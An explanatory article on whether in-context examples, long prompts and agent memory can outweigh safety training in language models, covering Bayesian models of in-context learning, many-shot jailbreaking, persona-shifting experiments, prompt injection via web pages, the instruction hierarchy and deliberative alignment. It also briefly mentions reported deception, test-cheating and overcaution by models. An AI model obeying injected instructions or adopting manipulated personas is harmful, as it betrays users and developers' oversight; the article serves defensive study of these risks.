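# How Context Can Override Trained Behaviour in Language Models

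## Trained behaviour, context and learning from context

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and on the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Developers use training to give a model dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many inputs, such as refusing harmful requests. Text in the context can influence a model to act against a disposition, and researchers disagree about how strong this influence can be.

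### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the true next tokens more probable, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. Repeating this step many times produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions. It also reproduces whatever patterns its training text contained, including false and abusive ones.

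Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People rank responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their rankings. The reward model then scores new responses from the language model, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

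All these stages use gradient-based shaping, which instils behaviour by repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve a training objective. For example, training raises the probability of a refusal in response to many harmful requests, such as requests for help with malware, and developers hope that the change carries over to requests outside the training set. It does not write an explicit rule into the network that forbids helping. A disposition is therefore the probability of a response given some text, and a different text can change that probability.

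### What fills the context

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and everyone who uses a given version uses the same weights. A tutoring service and a legal research tool can therefore run on the same version and behave quite differently because their operators supply different instructions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which updates the weights, from prompt-level optimisation, which searches for instructions or examples that improve behaviour when the model runs.

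A chat assistant's context begins with system instructions, which the operator of the service writes and the user often does not see. The conversation follows, including the model's own earlier replies, along with any documents that the user attaches or a search system retrieves.

Agents gather far more context. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The context contains descriptions of the tools from the start. Each time the agent runs a program, opens a file or fetches a web page, the result is added to the context and can affect the next step. The agent also writes text for its own later use. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise it and continues from the summary and the five most recently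 accessed files. Agents also save other notes in files. Text like this, kept outside the weights and put back into the context in later sessions, is an agent's memory. One of Anthropic's Claude models used such notes while playing Pokémon to keep tallies across thousands of game steps. After each reset of its context, it read the notes and continued playing.

After a model has worked for some hours, the developer may have written only a small part of its context. The rest is web pages, program output and the model's own earlier text. However, the influence of this text does not grow in proportion to its length. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows, and that some deteriorate faster than others.

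### Learning from examples

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its context, with no change to its weights. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, illustrate it with a dozen short lines. One line labels "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as *bar*, and another labels a description of a gorgeous evening with old friends as *foo*. The last line describes a place the writer would not go back to, and a base model labels it *bar*. Nothing in pretraining gave *foo* and *bar* these meanings, so the model must have picked up the rule from the earlier lines. Researchers call each worked example a shot.

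Gao and Gao also traced how the rule gets from the examples to the answer in three base models of three to four billion weights. The models use attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. About twenty heads in the middle layers mark each label with the type of sentence that preceded it, pleasant or unpleasant. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers find the labels whose mark matches that sentence's type and copy them towards the output. The process amounts to a memory lookup, and Gao and Gao found no step in it that resembles the weight adjustments of training. If a new prompt leaves out the examples, the model starts without that memory.

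*Foo* and *bar* had no prior meaning for the examples to override. A harder test swaps meaningful labels, so that every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". The examples then contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six two-way classification tasks with 16 examples of each class. They marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would score close to 0%, and guessing would score 50%. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with all of them swapped. Small models' scores barely changed and often stayed above 50%.

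Google's PaLM dropped to as little as 31% under swapped labels, while Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on instructions, never followed them better than chance. Instruction training had made the model rely more on the labels' ordinary meaning. The effect is not always that strong, since OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was also instruction-trained and could still follow swapped labels. Further training can also reduce this reliance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes models that could follow swapped labels on some datasets after training on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels, although that training included no swapped labels.

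More recent work suggests that even a small model can learn to use changed labels if it sees enough examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta with eight billion weights, up to eight examples with swapped labels. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.4% without examples to 47.4% with eight, which is about chance. The model no longer followed the old rule reliably, but it hadn't learned the new one. Krishna Kumar concludes that a handful of examples cannot redefine what labels mean in models of this size. But accuracy on the sentiment tasks was falling as examples were added, and the test stopped at eight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave the same model more examples, using sentences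 from financial news. It eventually used the rearranged labels, though it needed substantially more examples than it had needed to start answering in line with an unfamiliar personality.

For a small model, changing the weights is still more reliable than giving examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The model did very poorly with examples in the prompt and significantly better with fine-tuning.

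### Prior, evidence and log-odds

The swapped labels set a prior against evidence. A prior is the probability a model gives to a behaviour before the context supplies any evidence about it. Evidence is anything in the context that would be more likely if that behaviour were the fitting one. To add up the two, researchers convert probabilities into log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

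log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of one half has log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.001 has log-odds of ln(0.001/0.999), about −6.9, and a probability of 0.999 has log-odds of about +6.9. The unit is the nat. On this scale Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes a plain sum, and Bigelow and colleagues use it in this form:

log-odds after the context = log-odds before it + log-likelihood ratio

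The last term is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the text in the context if the behaviour applies and its probability if the behaviour does not. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.001 of answering in some unusual way, and each example in the context is twice as likely under that way of answering as under the model's normal one. Each example then adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to this term.

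| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 5 | −3.4 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 15 | +3.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 | +7.0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The log-odds rise at a steady rate, but the probability barely changes over the first five examples and then rises through most of its range over the next ten. A tester who stopped at five examples would see the unusual manner in about 3% of answers and might conclude that the model wouldn't adopt it.

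The last column gives the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a response. Lower values mean a more likely response, and a certain response has a value of 0. For rare responses it is almost exactly the log-odds with the sign reversed, but for common ones the two measures differ, as the lower rows show. Pretraining consists of lowering the average negative log-likelihood over the training text. The measure is also useful for studying rare behaviour, because a researcher can calculate it for a response the model would give once in a million attempts, whereas a sample of a few thousand answers would probably not include that response.

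Actual models accumulate evidence more slowly than the table implies. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula in which the total evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N raised to the power 1 − α, so later examples count for less than earlier ones. They estimate α from the model's behaviour. With an illustrative α of 0.5, the even point in the table would come after about a hundred examples instead of ten. Their predictions for Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it may not describe what the network does on any single prompt. Krishna Kumar cites earlier findings that in-context learning violates some rules of strict Bayesian reasoning.

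Log-odds help make sense of swapped labels, even if they are used only for accounting. Gao and Gao measured in nats how strongly a model prefers one label to the other, and split that preference into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the meaning of the words. The two parts add together when the labels are ordinary and oppose each other when the labels are swapped. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, the examples contributed 1.07 nats and the words' meaning contributed 1.10 in the opposite direction, which left −0.03, nearly a tie. In the eight-billion-weight version, the figures were 3.90 and 2.85, which left +1.05 nats in favour of the examples, or odds of nearly three to one. Post-training the four-billion-weight version multiplied both parts by about 2.5 and barely changed the balance between them.

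### Why it matters whether context can undo training

One reason for optimism about AI is that developers can shape networks directly through their weights. This is less valuable if text in a model's context can later undo the result. In the calculation above, training could either lower the prior or reduce what each example adds. Cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million would only raise the number of examples needed for even odds from ten to twenty, whereas if examples added nothing, no number of them would be enough.

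Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples. This is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, the practice of filling a prompt with examples of compliance with harmful requests. However, this is a single comparison on a fairly small model, and the experiments with swapped labels show that some kinds of training do change how much examples influence a model.

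Developers want context to influence a model's behaviour. System instructions, a user's corrections and the contents of a file all reach the model through its context, as harmful prompts do. A useful assistant adopts a client's house style after three examples but does not become cruel even after three hundred examples of cruelty. It is an open question how far training can prevent the harmful kind of learning without losing the useful kind.

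There are three competing views of how context affects trained behaviour. The first is that training sets only a starting probability, which enough context can outweigh. The second is that training also governs how a model responds to context. The third is that context selects among characters the model has already learned. These views differ on whether safety training slows learning from examples or only delays its effect; whether ordinary long conversations move a model away from its trained character; whether the texts, notes and memories that an agent accumulates change its values; and whether more capable models are easier or harder for context to move.

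## The view that training sets only a starting probability

A text predictor makes better guesses when it can identify the kind of document it is continuing. After "Albert Einstein was", a short biography usually gives a nationality, while a physics textbook may go straight to relativity. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that learning from examples is a by-product of this skill. They use the word "concept" for whatever determines the kind of document. On their account, pretraining leaves the model with a stock of concepts and a probability for each. The text in the context raises some of these probabilities and lowers others, and the model's next output is an average over all the concepts:

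P(output | context) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, context) × P(concept | context)

One prompt from Xie and colleagues contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then stops after "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is improbable text, because biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". However, every line fits a concept in which a nationality follows a name, and fits other concepts less well. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of text, that the right concept comes to dominate as the number of examples grows. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure.

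The theory also requires that the model learned the concept in pretraining, with a starting probability above zero. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with the length of each example. Adding examples did not help when the prompts followed concepts absent from the training text. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

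They did not study safety training, but the view that training sets only a starting probability extends their account to dispositions. Pretraining text contains both careful refusals and eager help with crime, so a base model learns to produce either. Post-training makes refusals far more probable but does not remove the pattern of eager help. A context full of compliance with harmful requests is evidence that this pattern applies.

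### Why post-training might only move the prior

The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives some support to this. Developers often reward good responses while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this penalised form among the main methods for aligning language models. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a well-known form:

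new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

Taking logarithms and comparing a harmful answer with a refusal gives:

new log-odds = old log-odds − (reward for refusing − reward for the harmful answer) / λ

Suppose refusing earns 1 more unit of reward than answering, and λ is 0.1. Training then subtracts 10 nats from the log-odds of the harmful answer, which divides its odds by about 22,000. If the reward gap is the same after every context, so is the subtraction. Each example in a prompt then adds as much evidence as it did before training, and training changes only the starting log-odds.

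This is an ideal case. Actual training does not reach the best trade-off and covers a limited range of contexts, so its effect on a prompt with hundreds of examples depends on how it generalises.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result about outweighing a prior. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and the other ill behaved:

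P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

Here w is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. The theorem assumes that w is above zero and that the ill-behaved source's average score is no higher than some negative number g, whatever text comes before. It also assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable, meaning that the next sentence from the ill-behaved source adds, on average, more than d nats of evidence for that source, however much ill-behaved text has already appeared.

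Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below g + ε. Its length in sentences is:

(1/d) × ( ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the ill-behaved source would produce. On average, each one adds at least d to the log-odds of that source, so the prompt only has to be long enough to cancel the low prior. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so even a tiny weight gives little protection. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/w) at between 18 and 30 and d at between 5 and 20. At the safest end of those ranges, the ill-behaved source has a weight of about one in ten trillion and each sentence adds 5 nats, so seven sentences are enough when ε is 0.1.

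The same method applies to some common defences. Opening every context with instructions to behave well lengthens the prompt needed to produce bad behaviour, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. Generating n responses and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/d sentences to that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals enter the context and count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so a user who works in small steps needs more text in total than one who sends a single long prompt.

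Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, had it write a series of sentences, and put these in the original model's context. After about three sentences, the original's responses had shifted substantially towards the copy's. A standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the shift by about one sentence. Because nobody can extract an ill-behaved source from a real model, they used the copy as a stand-in, which makes the estimates of w and d rough.

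The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but it may not fit in the model's context. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could protect a well-aligned model. They also show that the evidence per sentence does not have to stay above a fixed amount. It can shrink in proportion to n^(−η), where n is the number of sentences so far and η is below 1, because the total evidence still grows without limit. If it shrank faster than 1/n, the total would level off, and context of this kind could never outweigh a sufficiently low prior.

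### Zero probability and missing capacity

If w is exactly zero, ln(1/w) is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so prior odds of zero stay at zero after evidence of any finite strength.

The last step in a language model, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero, so ordinary training does not rule out any response completely. But the theorem also requires some part of the model to produce the behaviour reliably. A model gives a tiny probability to the text of a correct proof of a mathematical result far beyond its ability, because it gives a tiny probability to every string of that length. This does not mean that some part of the model reliably produces correct proofs, and a prompt cannot increase the weight of a part that does not exist.

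A developer can therefore do more by removing a capacity than by making its use less likely. If a model never learned how to make a particular toxin, examples of compliance might make it willing to answer, but its instructions would probably be wrong. The artificial-text experiments showed this on a small scale when models failed on unfamiliar concepts. Removing a capacity is still not a complete safeguard, because a long context can contain the missing facts, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unfamiliar concepts by recombining familiar parts.

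### A formula for the tipping point

Neither of these theories specifies how many examples a real model needs. Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula for this number from the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, which they used to compare the hypothesis that a certain persona applies, such as a psychopathic one, with the hypothesis that it does not. A persona is the character a model is enacting, including its manner, values and self-description.

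Each example in the context is a question with the answer the persona would give. The assumption is that a hypothesis loses likelihood in proportion to the number of answers that contradict it. After N examples, no answers contradict the hypothesis that the persona is present and all N contradict the hypothesis that it is absent, so the evidence for the persona should grow in proportion to N.

In practice, the benefit of each further example falls roughly as a power law, as Anil and colleagues found in their work on many-shot jailbreaking. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A × n^(−α), where A sets the size of the first contribution and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later ones shrink. Adding up the contributions gives approximately:

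A × ( 1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α) ) ≈ ( A / (1 − α) ) × N^(1 − α)

With γ for A/(1 − α) and β for 1 − α, the whole model is:

log-odds = b + γN^β

The intercept b is the log-odds of the persona before any examples, and it is negative for a persona that training has suppressed. The rate γ measures how strongly examples count, and the exponent β measures how well later examples keep their force. If β were 1, every example would count equally. The usual conversion from log-odds gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona:

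P = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(b + γN^β) )

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and then flattens out. One equation in the paper has the opposite sign inside this function, apparently by mistake, since the persona would then become less likely as examples accumulated. The persona reaches even odds when the evidence exactly cancels the prior:

N* = ( −b / γ )^(1/β)

### Tests on persona questionnaires

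Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five questionnaires. Three cover psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and the others cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 items that ask "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer is "yes" to half the items and "no" to the rest, so a model cannot match it by repeating one word. The researchers put up to 128 answered items in the context, sampled 100 random sequences for each setting, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on a new item. The main experiments used post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

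They also varied the strength of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers, called a vector, to its internal activity as it runs. To build the vector, they took the average activity in one layer on text that fits the persona and subtracted the average on text that does not. With m for the strength of the steering and a for the model's sensitivity to it, the formula becomes:

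log-odds = am + b + γN^β

The steering term does not depend on N, so steering towards a persona should have the same effect as raising its prior and shift the whole learning curve towards fewer examples. As predicted, models steered towards the persona adopted it after fewer examples, and models steered away from it needed more. Bigelow and colleagues summarise this by saying that examples act like accumulating evidence, while steering nudges the model's prior tendency. This works only within a range. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, even with long contexts, and steering had no clear effect in another small model, Phi-4-mini.

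The formula's predictions correlated with Llama's behaviour on held-out data at r = 0.98, averaged over the five questionnaires. For the crossover points, the correlation was r = 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

These correlations are high, but the held-out data came from the same questionnaires at other steering strengths. The tests therefore show that the formula can fill in gaps between measured strengths, but not that it can predict how many examples a persona would need if no one had measured it yet. The formula also has four adjustable parameters, and a different theory that produced S-shaped curves might fit about as well, so the close fit does not establish that models reason by Bayes' rule.

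The steering result is more informative about training because it shows that an intervention inside a network can change the starting probability of a behaviour while leaving the network's response to examples largely unchanged. Post-training could work the same way, but steering experiments alone cannot establish that it does.

### Why it matters which parameter training moves

The following figures are illustrative. The baseline row uses a prior of 0.001, a rate γ of 1 and an exponent β of 0.5, so the evidence is the square root of the number of examples. Each of the other rows changes one quantity.

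| Prior | γ | β | Examples needed for even odds | Probability after 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 48 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.5 | 191 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 191 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.25 | 2,276 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 | never | 0.001 |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer raises the crossover from about 48 examples to about 191. Halving the rate γ has the same effect, because either change doubles the ratio of b to γ, which the formula then squares. Halving the exponent raises the crossover much more.

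The difference is larger with a long context. A model that can read a million tokens can fit 10,000 examples of 100 tokens each. With γ at 1 and β at 0.5, these examples supply 100 nats of evidence. To keep the crossover out of reach by lowering the prior alone, training would have to make the behaviour rarer than about 4 in 10^44. If training left the prior at 0.001, it would only have to reduce γ from 1 to a little under 0.07.

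Ordinary safety tests cannot distinguish these cases. When a developer sends harmful requests without examples, the four models with a prior of 0.001 all comply once in a thousand attempts, although one reaches even odds after 48 examples and another never does. The model with a prior of one in a million looks a thousand times safer than the others, but it needs no more examples to reach even odds than the model with half the rate. To estimate γ and β, a tester has to vary the number of examples and measure how the log-odds change.

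On this view, post-training mainly changes b, as Arora and colleagues concluded for Llama 3.1 8B. It may also make each example stronger evidence. Wolf and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Llama 2 base model and estimated that each sentence carried about one fifth as much evidence as in the chat version. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so that a sample of it is stronger evidence. If they are right, this effect could undo much of the benefit of a lower prior. In the table's terms, training that cut the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million but doubled γ would leave the crossover at 48 examples.

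### Context as a temporary change of weights

Training changes weights and context does not, which might suggest that training has a deeper hold on behaviour. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, weaken this contrast. Current language models are built from transformer blocks. In each block, attention heads bring in information from the context, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Let a be the output of the attention heads for the current token without the context, and let δ be what the context adds to it. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, W. The same product can come from leaving out the context and changing the matrix:

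W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the squared length of a, so the result is Wδ, which is exactly what the context contributed. ΔW is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and other researchers have edited single facts in a language model by making changes of this kind to its weights.

Dherin and colleagues extend the result to a full stack of blocks. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, they compared the normal calculation with one that removed the context and altered the weights instead. The outputs agreed to about one part in a million. In a similar experiment, fine-tuning on the examples reduced the model's error in much the same way as placing them in the context. This supports the view that training does not shield a model's behaviour from context, because any change that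 context makes to the output could also have come from some change to the weights.

However, the equation holds for every context and every set of weights, including random ones. It holds for a context that barely affects the output and for one that reverses a trained disposition, so it is not evidence that context can outweigh training. The matrix ΔW also changes from one token to the next. In general, no fixed change to the weights exactly reproduces the effect of a context, although Dherin and colleagues found a good approximation in a one-layer model.

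They also rewrite the sequence of changes as gradient descent, the procedure used in training, though they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written this way. The equivalence describes what a model outputs, not how it computes the output, so it is compatible with the memory lookup that Gao and Gao traced.

### Small models and yes-or-no questions

These experiments may not represent deployed systems. Companies deploy much larger models, which often reason at length before answering and then write long replies or take actions. Answering "yes" to a statement such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" is also very different from deceiving a user.

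Bigelow and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as the version in their main tests. The formula fitted equally well (r = 0.98), and the model began to match the personas after only a few examples, so the larger size did not make it more resistant. The formula also fitted well with three possible answers instead of two, with r = 0.96 on the task with rearranged labels for financial news. It fitted less well on personas that models readily adopt, such as an interest in science (r = 0.87). In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, which used free text, the model's behaviour also shifted after a few sentences.

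None of these tests involved an agent doing real work. The examples in the questionnaires all favour the same behaviour, whereas an agent's context mixes the operator's instructions, ordinary requests, the model's own refusals and perhaps some hostile text. The formula can in principle combine evidence for and against a behaviour, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test it on such a mixture.

Their choice of behaviours is a further limitation. They picked questionnaires on which they expected models to match the persona almost perfectly within 128 examples, because they wanted to observe the whole curve. This is sensible for studying the curve's shape, but it leaves out any disposition that examples fail to shift. A developer who wants training to withstand a long context needs to know whether such dispositions exist.

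## The view that training also governs how a model responds to context

Context can affect a model's output only through the model's weights, which training sets. The weights determine how much an example, a document or a user's insistence changes the output. On this view, training sets both the starting probability of a behaviour and how much context can shift it. Developers could therefore strengthen or weaken a model's susceptibility to context, as they can any other disposition.

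The swapped-label experiments fit this view. Flan-PaLM followed reversed labels less than PaLM did, and symbol tuning made Flan-PaLM models follow them more, so further training changed how much the same examples affected a model's answers. But when the number of examples is fixed, weaker evidence from each example can't be distinguished from a lower starting probability that the labels are reversed.

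Under Bayes' rule, training can also affect how strongly context counts as evidence, because the trained model supplies both of the probabilities that the evidence term compares. Suppose a web page orders an email assistant to forward a user's messages to a stranger. If the model treats web pages as a source of orders, the text is strong evidence that forwarding is the right next step. If the model has learned that such text appears on web pages regardless of what the user wants, the two probabilities are equal, so the evidence term is zero however many times the page repeats the order.

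Arora and colleagues found that the effect of training depends on the method. They trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further to favour one source. Modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the starting probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also changed what the models had learned about every source. As this training continued, the shape of the learning curve changed and every formula they tried fitted it less well. The training also made typical text from the favoured source less probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a change only in the starting probabilities, and they suggest that post-training may have used too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change more than that.

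### The argument from gradient-based shaping

In their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave gradient-based shaping a central role and estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay's main arguments and disputes several of them in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents cannot see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and the child may do the opposite of what they intend. Even so, most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well. AI developers, by contrast, can calculate how to change every weight in a network to make a desired output more likely. Belrose and Pope argue that training would also remove hidden motives, because it would take apart any circuitry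 devoted to a secret plan and reuse it for something that improved performance. Developers can also control everything a model reads, and can reset it and repeat an experiment.

Byrnes replies that much of this applies only to systems like current language models, because a system that kept adjusting its own weights would differ from the one its developers had tested as soon as it learned something new. Belrose answers in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that developers could include such learning in their experiments and observe its effects in different environments. She denies that the argument depends on language models, and says it holds as long as developers optimise the system's internals directly instead of relying on incentives or prompts.

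Byrnes exempts language models from the newspaper problem because reading changes their context, not their weights. But an agent with months of saved notes also differs from the fresh copy its developers tested. Belrose's answer would work here too, but only if developers test models that already have long and varied contexts.

The argument has a more basic gap. Gradient descent changes weights according to the outputs a model produces in training. If a model behaves badly only after a kind of context that never occurs in training, the bad behaviour does not affect the training objective. Training may still remove it indirectly, if the behaviour shares circuitry with something that does occur in training.

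Some later evidence on training has been encouraging. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, lists worrying behaviour in early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, including deception by OpenAI's o1 and cheating on software tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The author wrote an internal memo about the danger in 2025 and later judged that the memo had not aged well. This is evidence about whether reinforcement learning produces bad dispositions, but much weaker evidence about whether good ones survive a long context.

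### Jailbreaks as a form of control

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Belrose and Pope do not accept jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that he did not really understand this point. Another commenter explained that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so that human is still in control.

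This is a reasonable answer to the fear that models will escape all human control, but a poor defence of the developer's training, which the user's text has just overridden. A person who hides instructions in a web page controls the agent that obeys them, though neither the developer nor the user wanted that. The answer also assumes that somebody chose the text. If an agent changes its behaviour because of notes it has accumulated over several weeks, perhaps nobody is in control.

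### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have tried to train models to give some parts of the context more authority than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models are vulnerable because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They proposed ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and the results of tools such as web searches. Under their proposal, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

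"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of generated example. For instructions that fit together, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if the whole request were in the system message.

When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the user writes that the model is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The correct answer is a list of the verbs in the user's message. For web searches, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write text that would mislead the original model. They inserted this text into search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo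 to give its original answer anyway.

In terms of Bayes' rule, this second kind of training aims to reduce the evidence from the inserted text to zero. In the simple case of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a constant reward gap subtracts a constant amount from the log-odds of bad behaviour. If that amount is 10 nats, a context that had raised the log-odds to +5 now leaves them at −5, but one that had raised them to +20 still leaves them at +10. Training towards a fixed answer pushes the log-odds back to the same value in both cases, though it may not succeed for contexts outside the training set.

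Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Training on the hierarchy improved robustness on all their main tests, by up to 63%, and the two models did about equally well on general ability. They also tried describing the hierarchy in the system message, which gives the model more text to weigh but does not change how it weighs text, as training does. This worked much less well than training, although the two together sometimes gave the best results.

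The training made the model too cautious in some cases. On most tests it followed harmless lower-ranked instructions almost as often as the comparison model, but it did worse on innocent questions about the system message and on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected this caution to have little effect on normal use. They also said powerful attacks would probably still work.

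Later work suggests they were right. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes hidden instructions as a vulnerability nearly everywhere companies deploy language models. It also reports that no published method trains more than three or four levels of priority, or tests every pair of levels against each other. Its own hierarchy has five levels, and so ten pairs. Evidently models can learn to rank sources, but a persistent attacker can still find conflicts that models handle badly.

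### Reasoning over written rules

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed another method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They give a model the rules along with a request, and collect its reasoning and answer. A second model, which is also given the rules, selects good examples. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so it has to recall the rules from its weights. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge with access to the rules to score its answers.

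Reasoning about the rules before answering could make a model more resistant to context in two ways. First, the model adds a reminder of the rules to its own context just before the answer, however much text came earlier. Second, it can work out what the earlier text is for, and if it identifies two hundred examples of compliance as an attempt to manipulate it, it might give them no weight.

However, the model generates this reasoning from the same context. If that context leads it to conclude that the rules do not apply, the reasoning may justify the harmful answer. The method therefore depends on whether context can also override the model's habit of consulting the rules.

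*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argues that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications. It also argues that this improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes, and that resistance to deliberate attacks remains unsolved. This assessment is consistent with partial success, but the essay presents it as its author's intuitions, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It also does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

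### Are there too many contexts to cover?

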